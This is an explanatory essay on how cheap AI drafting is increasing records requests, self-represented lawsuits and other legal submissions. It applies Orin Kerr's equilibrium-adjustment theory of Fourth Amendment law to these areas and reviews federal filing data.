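# How capable AI upsets balances in law, and how legal doctrine may adjust

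## Legal rules that depend on the cost of using them

Many legal rights have no limit on how often people may use them. Anyone may sue, apply for a benefit or ask a government office for its records. Courts and government offices can usually cope because these actions take time, money or skill, and most people who could take them never do. Artificial intelligence (AI) that drafts legal text cheaply can upset this balance even if the wording of the law stays the same.

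Chautauqua County, in western New York, may be an example. The state's Freedom of Information Law gives people the right to request state and local government records. By June 2026 the county had received more than 600 requests that year, double the number at the same point in 2025, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). One lawyer was spending three to four days a week on them. The county has five days to respond to a request and 20 to complete its answer, and those deadlines don't change when the number of requests doubles. The law department asked for another paralegal, and in July the county legislature voted 18 to 1 to take $105,982 from its reserves, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature OKs new paralegal, security gates at airport* (2026).

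The county attorney, Emily Woodard, attributed the increase to ChatGPT and similar programs, with which people "can pump them out very quickly", but this was speculation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes companies that collect public records, sell what they learn from them, and now send requests in bulk across the United States. Some of the 600 may be theirs. Either way, New York had promised the records to anyone who asked, and the county could keep that promise while few people asked.

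Legislators misjudged this sort of demand even before AI. In 1974 Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request the records of federal agencies. A Senate committee expected the change to cost at most $40,000 a year, and a House committee at most $100,000. Agencies' FOIA costs for 1978 came to about $47.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Estimating FOIA Costs* (1980). The committees were estimating only the extra cost of the amendments, while the 1978 figure covered the whole Act, but that can hardly account for a gap of several hundred times. Antonin Scalia, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, complained in a 1982 essay (available online from the Cato Institute) that a single request had cost more than $400,000.

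The submission cost is the money, time, skill and stress it takes to file a claim, request, application or appeal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term for people's dealings with government, but it applies equally well to lawsuits between private parties. The response cost is what it takes for the court, agency or opponent to deal with a submission. A legal equilibrium is the balance between two sides that results from a rule and both costs. If either cost changes, the balance shifts even when the rule stays the same. When judges or legislators then change the rule to restore roughly the old balance, they make what the legal scholar Orin Kerr calls an equilibrium adjustment.

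A public records request can take far less work to make than to answer. Vermont's Public Records Act lets any person ask for records, and officials generally may not ask why. A Virginia company asked the town of Colchester for all the purchase orders it had issued between January 2020 and June 2025, a request that takes one sentence to write. Montpelier, the state capital, spent about 634 staff hours on 220 requests in 2025, or nearly three hours each, according to a VTDigger story that Newsday carried. One resident filed 70% of them, and the city had been relying on its other residents not to do the same.

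Five kinds of procedure rest on balances like this one:

- Litigation without a lawyer. A pro se litigant has to work out alone which papers to file and what to put in them. *The New Pro Se* (2026) treats this as a lasting feature of US civil courts, tied to the shortage of legal help that people can afford.
- Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. A rule of proportionality limits it: the discovery must be worth its cost, given the needs and stakes of the case.
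- Records requests, under FOIA or its state and foreign counterparts. The agency must find the documents, take out whatever the law exempts and release the rest.
- Patent examination, in which an official compares an invention with the prior art (everything publicly known before the application) to judge whether it is new and not obvious.
- Benefits adjudication, in which an agency decides whether a particular person qualifies for a payment such as disability benefit, and a tribunal or court may hear an appeal.

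### A model of who goes to court

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give a simple account of how a fall in submission cost changes what people do. Someone has a legal claim worth v if it succeeds. A lawyer costs p and wins with probability πL. Without a lawyer the person wins with a lower probability, πS, and has to put in drafting effort worth d. AI removes a share a of that effort, where a lies between 0 and 1. The person compares three payoffs and takes the largest:

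- hire a lawyer: πL·v − p
- self-represent: πS·v − (1 − a)d
- drop the matter: 0

Self-representation is better than dropping the matter when v is at least (1 − a)d / πS. Below that limit, the claim is too small to justify the drafting. Self-representation is better than hiring a lawyer when v is at most [p − (1 − a)d] / (πL − πS). Above that limit, the lawyer's better odds are worth the fee. People therefore represent themselves when their claims fall between the two limits. As a rises, the lower limit falls and the upper limit rises, so this range widens.

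Suppose, for illustration, that πL is 0.5, πS is 0.2, p is $2,000 and d is $900. Without AI, the lower limit is $4,500 and the upper limit is about $3,670, so no claim fits between them and nobody self-represents. People hire a lawyer for claims above $4,000 and drop the rest. If AI removes 60% of the drafting effort, d falls to $360 and the limits become $1,800 and about $5,470.

| Value of claim | Payoff with a lawyer | Payoff alone, no AI | Payoff alone, a = 0.6 | Choice without AI | Choice with AI |
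|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$1,500 | −$700 | −$160 | drop | drop |
| $2,000 | −$1,000 | −$500 | $40 | drop | self-represent |
| $3,000 | −$500 | −$300 | $240 | drop | self-represent |
| $5,000 | $500 | $100 | $640 | lawyer | self-represent |
| $6,000 | $1,000 | $300 | $840 | lawyer | lawyer |

Claims between $1,800 and $4,000 are new to the courts. Those between $4,000 and $5,470 would have been filed anyway, but with a lawyer. The person with the $5,000 claim is now much less likely to win, but is still $140 better off on average because they save $1,640 in costs and lose $1,500 in expected winnings.

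The change begins only when the drafting effort falls below a threshold, which is $800 with these numbers. Cutting the effort from $900 to $800 changes nobody's decision, but below $800 the band opens at $4,000 and begins to widen. In a real population, fees and odds vary, so the threshold would be less sharp, but a long period of little change followed by a quick rise would still not be surprising.

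The person with the $2,000 claim gains $40 by suing. The defendant may easily spend more than that on reading the complaint, and the court has costs too, but the claimant has no reason to count these response costs. Because the decision to file depends on the submission cost alone, a rule can produce a tolerable number of lawsuits for decades and then too many once that cost falls. It can also produce too few and then something closer to the right number, since many of the claims that people drop are good ones. The model does not establish whether the larger number of lawsuits is better.

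Schmitz and colleagues point out that individuals seldom make the financially best choice, though this kind of model often describes a whole population fairly well. A more serious concern is that Zhang and colleagues fix the odds of success to isolate the effect of drafting cost, and the results are very sensitive to those odds. If a stays at 0.6 and πS rises from 0.2 to 0.3 because AI also improves the argument, the band runs from $1,200 to $8,200. If πS instead falls to 0.1 because judges throw out badly founded complaints, the band shrinks to between $3,600 and $4,100. The lawyer's fee matters as well. If AI reduced it to $1,000, with the original odds, only people with claims between $1,800 and about $2,130 would represent themselves. Just as many claims would reach court as with the higher fee, but most would be brought by a lawyer, so a count of pro se filings would miss nearly all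 of the increase.

The evidence from the courts fits the model reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues studied civil cases in 89 federal districts. Excluding prisoner petitions, the share of cases with a self-represented party had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. It was 11.6% in fiscal 2022, which ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Relative to prisoner petitions in the same districts, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after correcting for an earlier trend. Prisoner petitions are an imperfect comparison because about nine in ten were already filed without a lawyer, which left little room for that share to rise. An estimate using odds instead of percentage points, which is less affected by that ceiling, also shows a clear increase.

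The breakdown by type of case is more informative than the total. Self-representation grew most where plaintiffs have to write a complaint. In civil rights suits, it rose from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in fiscal 2025. It fell in social security appeals, where representatives with capped fees take most of the cases. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form, though a general increase in litigiousness might be expected to raise them too. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open, since other gradual changes could have happened as chatbots spread.

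Their model also starts with a person who already has a dispute, but AI may affect how many disputes arise. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues on theoretical grounds that AI affects litigation in two opposing ways. Cheaper litigation brings more cases to court and weakens the incentive to settle, while cheaper drafting lets people write fuller contracts, which leave less to fight over. The net result is uncertain in contract and property law, where both effects apply. Thompson expects litigation to rise in accident law and the rest of tort, because parties such as two drivers who collide have no contract with each other.

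### Whose costs fall

So far only the sender has had help from AI. AI affects a legal equilibrium in one of three ways, depending on which side's costs fall.

AI may reduce the work for the sender only. Woodard described this in Chautauqua County, where residents use chatbots to write requests that a lawyer must read. Submissions rise and each takes as long to answer as before, so the total work of answering them grows in proportion to their number.

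The cost may fall only for the office that receives the request. A records office that can search its files and black out exempt passages by machine handles the same requests with fewer staff hours, or clears its backlog. Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help 'fight AI with AI'* (2026) raises the prospect of near self-service, with answers within hours. The relief might be partly temporary, because an answer is more useful the same day than the next year, so more people will make requests.

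The work may also shrink for both sides. Suppose Montpelier received twice as many requests and needed half as long for each. Its staff would still work 634 hours, but requesters would get twice as many answers, so the balance between them and the city would change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, a lawyer for journalists, writes that federal agencies including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Archives have tried AI on FOIA work. He considers it low-risk for acknowledging requests and sorting out duplicates, but much riskier for the core decisions under the Act. Recipients of requests may therefore save time first on clerical work and later, if at all, on work that needs a lawyer.

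Schmitz and colleagues distinguish quantitative flooding, in which more submissions strain an institution, from qualitative flooding, in which longer or more complex submissions do. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals when agencies refuse a request, faces both. Its director, Liz Wagenseller, told NewtownPANow (2026) of a "huge spike" in appeals and of people submitting "pages and pages of defense", often containing invented or inaccurate material. When an extra page takes the writer almost no effort, only the reader has a reason to want a shorter submission. A cap on the number of appeals per person would do nothing about a single 80-page appeal, and the choice model above doesn't account for length because it covers only the decision whether to file.

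The abilities AI had by late 2026 favour the sender. It can explain rules in plain language, write complaints and applications, fill in forms and navigate websites. People do not yet seem to use all of these abilities. In almost all of the 84 surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues had collected by August 2026, AI wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. AI's performance on harder legal work is uneven. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which makes some legal benchmarks of its own, but they also report results from independent ones. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, the best score rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. The Legal Agent Benchmark has longer assignments, and a system passes one only if it meets every requirement. The best system passed about 25% of the assignments in October, up from 7% in May. In a separate evaluation, a model met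 about 83% of the individual requirements.

AI work that is mostly right helps people who file more than it helps the offices that must respond. A defendant must respond to a complaint even if it contains three errors. But an agency can't take back a passage it should have withheld, so someone still has to check every page before release, and that checking is a large part of the cost of responding. The pass rate more than tripled in five months, so this disadvantage could be short-lived, at least for offices that have the money and legal authority to use the tools.

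## Equilibrium adjustment: the theory and its extension beyond police searches

Kerr developed the idea of equilibrium adjustment to explain a body of law with a reputation for making no sense. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and courts have drawn hundreds of rules for particular situations from that phrase. Police need a warrant, a judge's written permission, to search a house, but not to search a car for the same evidence. They need one to listen to a phone call, but not to record which numbers someone dials. They also need one to measure the heat of a house's walls from the street, but not to fly over the house and photograph the backyard. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argued that many of these differences came from judges' responses to new technology in the past. In his account, judges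 tightened the rules when a new tool made evidence much easier to get and loosened them when it made evidence much harder to get.

### Year Zero

Kerr begins with an imaginary time, Year Zero, in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Criminals must act in person. Police may watch anyone in public and ask questions. To arrest someone, they need probable cause, meaning solid grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, and to search a home they normally need a warrant as well. These rules go back to the founding of the United States and have hardly changed. Together with the limits on what an officer can see and do without tools, they give the police a certain amount of power. Kerr claims only that this amount stays the same as long as nobody invents anything, not that it is the right amount.

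A flashlight lets an officer see into dark places. If the law regulates flashlights less strictly than other ways of looking, police power grows even though no rule has changed. The telephone reduced police power, because conspirators could talk from home instead of walking to a meeting, when an officer might have followed them. Similarly, requests to Chautauqua County's records office became easier to write while the law stayed the same.

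Kerr argues that judges respond by choosing whichever rule brings police power back to roughly its earlier level. He compares them to drivers who keep a steady speed over hills by pressing the accelerator on the way up and easing off on the way down. Judges may do this by instinct, and they ignore small changes. Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the earlier level, not that they succeed, because past levels of police power are hard to measure.

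Courts have room to try to restore the old balance because the basic legal tests are vague. Police conduct a "search" when they intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and the Supreme Court has never settled what makes an expectation reasonable. Kerr calls this general test the principles layer of the law. Below it is an application layer of specific rulings, such as the ruling that using a drug-sniffing dog to check a car is not a search. The vague principle permits many different rulings, and in Kerr's view the old balance guides the choice among them.

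### Cars and thermal imagers

Before cars, people moved contraband in sacks or wagons, slowly and more or less in view. By the 1920s a bootlegger could lock whiskey inside a Model T that looked like most other cars and drive for hours at the speed of a train. If judges had given cars the same protection as houses, the police could have done little on the roads to enforce Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe it held contraband.

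In his opinion, Chief Justice William Howard Taft relied on history. He reasoned that officers had traditionally searched ships without a warrant and that cars were the modern equivalent. Kerr's evidence for a different motive comes from outside the opinion. The government argued in its brief that the car had disturbed a "proper balance" between public authority and personal liberty. In 1923 Taft wrote to his brother that the car helped criminals escape punishment and that "we haven't as yet neutralized its effect".

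The letters are good evidence of what worried Taft but weaker evidence that the ruling restored an earlier balance. Kerr found no case in which anyone had challenged the search of a carriage or a buggy, so the old rule is largely a guess. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, doubts the comparison between cars and wagons. In *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011), he points out that people do more private things in cars than they did in wagons, especially since the Court treats motor homes as cars. If he is right, the Court gave the police more power than they had lost because of the car.

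In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), by contrast, the Court held by five votes to four that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a man's house from the street. They suspected him of growing marijuana under hot lamps, and the imager showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. In Year Zero, they would have had to go inside to learn this. Scalia, writing for the majority, wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment took effect, and he was also thinking of future devices that might see through walls. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, shared the concern about technology but thought this crude device had not yet changed much.

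Kerr thinks the two opinions differ only on whether the time to adjust had come. Slobogin thinks neither opinion was restoring an earlier balance. He argues that anyone on the road could tell from the smoke which parts of a colonial house were warm, so a judge who wanted to recreate that period would have allowed the imager. This stretches the history, since smoke shows that a fire is burning but not how hot a particular wall is. His other objection is harder to answer. Scalia limited the rule to technology that is "not in general public use", so protection may lapse once ordinary people own the device. By then it is probably cheap enough for the police to use every day. A court trying to hold privacy at its old level would be unlikely to include that exception.

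### Wiretaps: a correction that took 39 years

Roy Olmstead smuggled whiskey from Canada to Seattle and ran the business by telephone. Federal agents tapped the lines outside his house and offices. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court held by five to four that this was not a search. Chief Justice Taft's majority opinion compared the wires to public highways.

In 1920 only about a third of American homes had a telephone, most of them on lines shared with other families, and many people thought it improper to use one for social calls. No earlier reported criminal case had involved federal agents tapping telephones. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that the government had once needed to break into a house to reach someone's private papers, and that the Fourth Amendment had to cover the subtler methods that science had made possible.

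The Court adopted his view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after agents had fixed a microphone to a public phone booth to record a man placing illegal bets. It overruled *Olmstead*, explaining in a single sentence that a narrower reading would ignore the "vital role" of the public telephone in private communication. Kerr sees this as a clear case of adjustment because the telephone had taken the place of the private meeting. But for the 39 years between the two decisions, the Fourth Amendment did not protect callers from a wiretap on the public street.

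In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Court declined to protect the phone numbers a person dials. Callers had once given the number to a human operator, who was free to tell the police, and the Court saw no reason for automation to change the result. Kerr treats *Smith* and *Katz* as a pair. In his account, the warrant for listening to a call replaces the warrant for entering the room where conspirators met, and open access to dialed numbers replaces the officer's freedom to stand in the street and see who visited whom. Slobogin objects that eighteenth-century investigators would have needed superhuman powers, or hundreds of colleagues, to do what a machine that logs every call can do. Kerr is right that *Smith* kept the legal limits on the police where they had been, and Slobogin is right that automation removed the work that had kept such surveillance rare.

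### Phone location

The Court has since given much more weight to that lost work. Police have never needed a warrant to follow a car on public roads, but following one for weeks took so many officers that they seldom did it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its location for 28 days. All nine Justices found that some kind of search had taken place. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, reasoned that before computers such long surveillance would have required a large team and several vehicles, and that the tracker had made it easy and cheap. *Jones* is the closest of Kerr's cases to the use of AI in legal procedure, because the police were doing something the law had always allowed and only the labor and expense had changed.

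*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phones. Police investigating a series of Radio Shack robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court ruled that this was a search, and observed that following a suspect for a long time had once been difficult, costly and therefore rare. It refused to apply the older third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they give to a business such as a bank, because it considered carrying a phone indispensable to modern life.

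In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the police had no suspect. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019, and witnesses thought he had been talking on a cell phone. In June officers obtained a geofence warrant ordering Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police looked more closely at nine of them and then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

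On June 29, 2026 the Court held that obtaining this data was a search, even though it covered only two hours and a company held it. The vote was 6 to 3 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but only four other Justices joined Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She repeated Scalia's phrase from *Kyllo* about preserving the old degree of privacy. She also noted that the records in *Carpenter* had placed the suspect about 101 times a day, somewhere within an area of up to four square miles, while Google's data typically located a phone 720 times a day, to within about 20 meters. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had been valid, so Chatrie may still lose.

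Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two should count as a search when an officer could tail him for just as long without a warrant. Kagan answered that the police could now go back in time and look at any place they liked. Both comparisons are accurate. The geofence adds little to officers' ability to follow a known suspect for two hours, but it adds a great deal to what they could otherwise have found out in June about strangers who had walked past a credit union in May. The theory doesn't specify which comparison to use, and the choice strongly affects the outcome.

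### Who picks the baseline

Slobogin saw this difficulty in 2011. In his reading of *Kyllo*, the majority measured privacy against the colonial period and the dissent against modern investigative tools, and the theory gives no way to decide which was right. He also argued that equilibrium adjustment is a disguised form of originalism, the view that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when it was adopted. He took Year Zero to be the late eighteenth century. If so, the theory has the usual problems of originalism. Historical records are thin, and many modern practices, such as drug tests in schools, have no colonial counterpart.

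In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, Kerr (2012) replied that the baseline can be any time before the technological change, whether 1791 or the year before the device appeared. He pointed to *Jones*, which the Court decided a few weeks after his earlier article came out. Scalia's majority opinion used the privacy of 1791 as its baseline, Alito's concurrence used the time before computers, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concurrence used the time before the digital age, yet all three concluded that there had been a search. Kerr also noted that originalists have been among the strongest opponents of such adjustments. Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Katz* because he believed that the Framers never meant the Fourth Amendment to cover eavesdropping.

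This answers the charge of originalism, but it leaves judges freer than before to choose a baseline that suits them. Slobogin had predicted that the theory would fit *Jones* whichever side won. Kerr concedes that the theory frames the debate without settling who is right, which he considers a reasonable aim for a theory about thousands of cases and many judges. This seriously limits the theory's use for forecasting. One can expect judges to notice a large shift in power and resist it, but it is much harder to predict how far they will go.

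Another doubt about the idea of a "balance" is that police power has no unit of measurement. One might count solved crimes, the hours of surveillance an officer can carry out, or how much of private life the police can see, and a new tool may increase one of these without changing the others. The telephone let conspirators talk without being seen by an officer on the street, but it also made wiretapping possible, and there is no way to calculate which side gained more. The lack of a unit is probably less of a problem when a change is large and favors only one side, as when GPS made it cheaper to follow a car for a month.

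People may no longer want the old balance, even if judges can measure it. Slobogin observes that people who know about twentieth-century police states may care more about the collection of personal data than the colonists did. Kerr accepts that his method "always plays defense." It restores the old balance without improving on it, so it doesn't help anyone who thought the police had too much power before the new technology.

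### Reasons to restore, and to wait

Kerr recommends equilibrium adjustment as well as describing it, partly because judges cannot measure how a new search rule will affect crime or privacy but do have experience of how the old rule worked. He compares them to someone who was comfortable in a light jacket, hears that the temperature has dropped by fifteen degrees, and picks a heavier jacket without calculating any heat transfer.

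He also argues that a shared aim keeps nine Justices from producing chaos, and he imagines a court without one. Three Justices follow the closest precedent, two always give new situations the highest protection, two always give them the lowest, and two weigh each case afresh. By his count, this court would require warrants for car searches by 5 to 4, and would allow GPS trackers and thermal imagers in public places without restriction by 7 to 2. Both results would increase technology's effect on police power, since cars had weakened the police and the new devices had strengthened them. Adjustment avoids this, and it keeps the law fairly stable because rules change only when the facts do. The actual Justices have held different judicial philosophies, but almost all of them, with the exception of Justice Black, have been willing to adjust.

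Kerr thinks the method works only if courts act slowly. Until a technology, its uses and its social effects have settled, judges cannot know which way to adjust, how far, or what category of things to regulate. He therefore advises the Supreme Court to turn down cases about new technology until then. The alternative is to make temporary rules, which he thinks is generally worse.

*Olmstead* fits this advice to wait, since the Court ruled before most homes had a telephone and needed four decades to undo the result. The history of geofence warrants fits it less well. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began to store location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled almost a year later, on a procedure that Alito's dissent called obsolete. The decision still matters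 for other phone-location data, but for geofences, Google's engineers had restored much of the old privacy before the Court did. A court that waits for a technology to settle may never rule if the technology changes faster than a case can move through the courts.

### Four conditions outside policing

Kerr accepts that courts do not restore every balance that technology upsets. One of his counterexamples is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. As trains, cars and telephones tied the national economy together, the power of Congress grew enormously. Judges treated the new technology as a reason to change the balance between Congress and the states, and not even the most committed originalist on the Court in 2011 proposed restoring the old one. Kerr also excludes some areas of Fourth Amendment law from his theory, including the remedies for an illegal search.

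It isn't safe to assume that equilibrium adjustment applies to court procedure or administrative law. Darrell Miller's *Second Amendment Equilibria* (2021) extends the theory from searches to gun rights, but the two areas are similar. Both rights are constitutional guarantees from 1791, and weapons have changed as much as surveillance has. Rules about complaints, records requests and benefit claims seldom have such a starting point.

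One of Kerr's own examples comes closer. In 1886 the Court barred the government from ordering people to hand over records of their financial transactions. After Congress passed an antitrust law, investigators found that evidence of violations was mostly on paper. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Court allowed such orders unless complying would be too burdensome, a limit much like the ones judges now apply in discovery.

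Four conditions made adjustment possible in Fourth Amendment law, and it seems reasonable to look for them elsewhere:

- There is an earlier balance that people can identify.
- Someone has the authority to change the rule or its interpretation.
- The wording leaves room to adjust, as "reasonable" and "undue" do.
- There is enough time for a correction to arrive while it is still useful.

The table rates the first three for US law. The ratings are rough judgements, and a specialist in any one area might raise or lower them.

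| Area | Identifiable baseline | Authority to adjust | Open-textured wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation without a lawyer | Strong: the self-represented share was steady for nearly two decades | Partial: judges manage their cases, but Congress largely decides who may sue | Partial: judges can dismiss an implausible claim, but only after someone has filed it |
| Discovery | Partial: costs differ widely from case to case | Strong: the trial judge can narrow a request | Strong: "proportional", "undue burden" |
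| Records requests | Partial: agencies count requests, but legislators set no intended number | Weak: most changes need a new statute | Weak: anyone may ask, and deadlines are fixed |
| Patent examination | Partial: the standard moves with the skill of each field | Partial: courts interpret the standard, and the patent office sets procedure | Strong: "obvious" |
| Benefits adjudication | Partial: agencies record claims, but not the eligible people who never apply | Partial: agencies can change procedure, but not who qualifies | Partial: medical judgement within fixed eligibility rules |

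Discovery is the easiest to adjust. A judge who thinks AI has made requests too easy to write, or objections about cost too easy to exaggerate, can act on that in the next dispute without waiting for a new rule. Records requests are the hardest, because statutes set the deadlines. New York's law gives Chautauqua County five days, and a lawyer cannot interpret that to mean ten. The county is hiring a paralegal in the meantime, but any real change has to come from the state legislature.

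Even where agencies keep good statistics, people can disagree about the baseline. After Congress strengthened FOIA in 1974, the Act soon cost far more than Congress had expected. A reformer who wants to restore the balance could start from what Congress expected in 1974, what agencies were doing a few years later, or what they were doing just before ChatGPT, and these choices would lead to very different laws.

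The case for restoring the old balance is also weaker here than in Fourth Amendment law. A judge who protects the level of privacy people had in 1791 can say that the country adopted the Fourth Amendment with roughly that level in mind. But nobody adopted the cost of drafting a complaint as a limit on lawsuits, and it kept out good claims along with bad ones. A legislature could decide that AI has at last let people use rights they had only on paper, and leave the new balance alone, much as judges did when railways and telephones enlarged the power of Congress.

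Judges also have a stake that they lacked in *Kyllo*, where the Court was deciding between the police and a suspect and neither outcome made its own work much harder. A court with too many filings has to handle part of the extra work itself. It is likely to notice an excess of lawsuits quickly, whereas it never saw the cases of people who could not afford to sue. Adjustments that keep cases out may therefore come sooner than adjustments that let them in, although Kerr's theory is symmetric between the two.

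An institution that responds to the extra work by making submissions harder may face countermeasures like those Kerr describes in police work. In one of his cases, a man put a ten-foot fence around his marijuana plants, the police flew over it at 1,000 feet, and the Court allowed this. Similarly, if an agency introduces a long form to slow people down, they may use AI to fill it in as easily as they used it to write the request.

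Extending equilibrium adjustment beyond police searches can help forecast legal change, but the extension is not settled law. No doctrine requires courts to return the number of filings to an earlier level, and a defendant cannot get a complaint dismissed by showing that lawsuits have become cheaper to write. Under the theory, the first place to look for change is vague wording that someone already has the power to interpret.

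The table leaves out time because that condition depends as much on AI as on the area of law. If Kerr is right that judges should wait for a technology to settle, they may wait a long time, because AI was still improving quickly at long legal assignments in 2026. Acting early is riskier for a legislature, which may be stuck for years with a mistake if it rewrites a records law around the chatbots of 2026, than for a trial judge, who can misjudge one discovery dispute and do better in the next.

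## Litigation volume: what the filing data show

Litigation without a lawyer has the clearest baseline of the five areas, because US federal courts have long recorded whether each party to a civil case had a lawyer. Three 2026 studies use court records to measure what has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Far more people now sue in federal court without a lawyer, and a growing number of complaints contain text that AI probably wrote. It is much less clear how many of these people would have sued anyway, or how good their claims are.

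### Federal cases since ChatGPT

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analyzed about 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to fiscal 2005. They left out prisoner petitions and organized mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one product. Before ChatGPT, an average of 23,210 cases a year had a self-represented party. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 41,490 did.

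| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases | Total cases implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% | about 216,000 |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | about 240,000 |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | about 217,000 |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | about 247,000 |

Year-to-year changes in the pro se share can be misleading. In 2023, pro se cases were already well above their old average, but their share was no higher than usual because lawyers filed more cases too. In 2024, total filings fell by about 23,000, so the share would have risen even if the number of pro se cases had stayed the same.

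Plaintiffs without lawyers account for almost all of the growth. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Those in which only the defendant had none fell from 4,650 to 3,896. A tool that makes it easier to start a lawsuit ought to have this effect, because defendants don't choose to be sued. All but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local cause, such as one court's new help desk, is very unlikely.

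*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and counts only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share of filings rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release and by about three points a year afterwards. The statistical model also allowed for an immediate jump at the release date, but the estimate, 1.1 points, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A sudden jump in 2023 would have been harder to attribute to a tool that people took up gradually. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 the share was 22.3%, which the model estimates is about eight points above the old trend.

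The choice model in the first section also implies a slow start followed by a faster rise, so AI fits this pattern well, but any other pressure that built up over the same three years would fit it equally well.

For roughly the same twelve months, Cohen-Sasson reports a share of 19.6%, and Shah and Levy report 19.9% when they use the same case-level database. The studies agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because both count the same lawsuits. Two of their other figures match only by coincidence. Cohen-Sasson's 16.9% is an average for the almost three years since ChatGPT's release, while Shah and Levy's 16.8% covers only fiscal 2025.

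### A small rise in the total

Federal courts have not seen a comparable surge in lawsuits overall. In Cohen-Sasson's data, quarterly filings averaged 36,697 before ChatGPT and 37,765 after it, an increase of 2.9%. Pro se plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases a quarter, while represented plaintiffs filed 1,017 fewer, a fall of 3.2%.

Shah and Levy report a much larger increase of 14.4%. They compare fiscal 2025, a high year, with the average for 2005 to 2022, and their count includes about 50% more cases. Fiscal 2024 would have shown almost no increase by the same measure.

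The small fall in represented cases might mean that some people replaced their lawyers with chatbots. Cohen-Sasson finds no clear sign of this. In civil rights, filings rose both with and without lawyers, and in the mixed category of "other statutory" cases, lawyers' filings were already declining before ChatGPT. But the totals fluctuate so much that several thousand people could have switched without a noticeable effect. Shah and Levy's figures imply that represented cases fell by about 27,000 between fiscal 2023 and 2024, more than the entire increase in pro se cases.

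### Where the increase is

Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into a simple half and a complex half, according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple half and barely moved in the complex half. The courts publish standard complaint forms for types that make up 63% of the simple cases, and for none of the complex ones. Easier drafting should make the most difference in cases that mainly require a clear account of the facts, so this pattern looks like good evidence that AI contributed to the rise.

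The contrast between categories is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general increase in self-representation adds far more percentage points where half the plaintiffs already have no lawyer than where only 3% have none. The flat categories are more informative. Before AI, people represented themselves in about 5% of copyright cases and 3% of patent cases, so an across-the-board rise of half would have added one to three points. Cohen-Sasson found a rise of only 0.14 points for intellectual property, against 7.4 for civil rights and 8.3 for other statutory cases, so something has changed in some kinds of lawsuit and not in others.

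The pro se share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and by 3.7 in immigration cases. Cohen-Sasson suggests that people may be less willing to go without a lawyer when their income or their right to stay in the country is at stake. AI may still have affected these areas, because the pro se share can fall while the number of pro se cases rises, if lawyers' filings rise faster.

Something like this may have happened in immigration. In the federal district of Vermont, pro se cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were asking a judge to order U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services to decide an application, such as one for a green card. Some applicants wait two years or more. The plaintiffs chose Vermont because its court is small and fast, and they shared instructions online. In a Reddit post that Shah and Levy reproduce, one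 person describes having Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to improve it.

### What happens inside the cases

Federal courts keep a docket for each case, a log of every motion, response, order and hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases, using data from the 54 of 94 districts that supply it in full. In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The number of cases per court must have risen by about 87%, so the increase in entries came more from additional cases than from additional entries per case.

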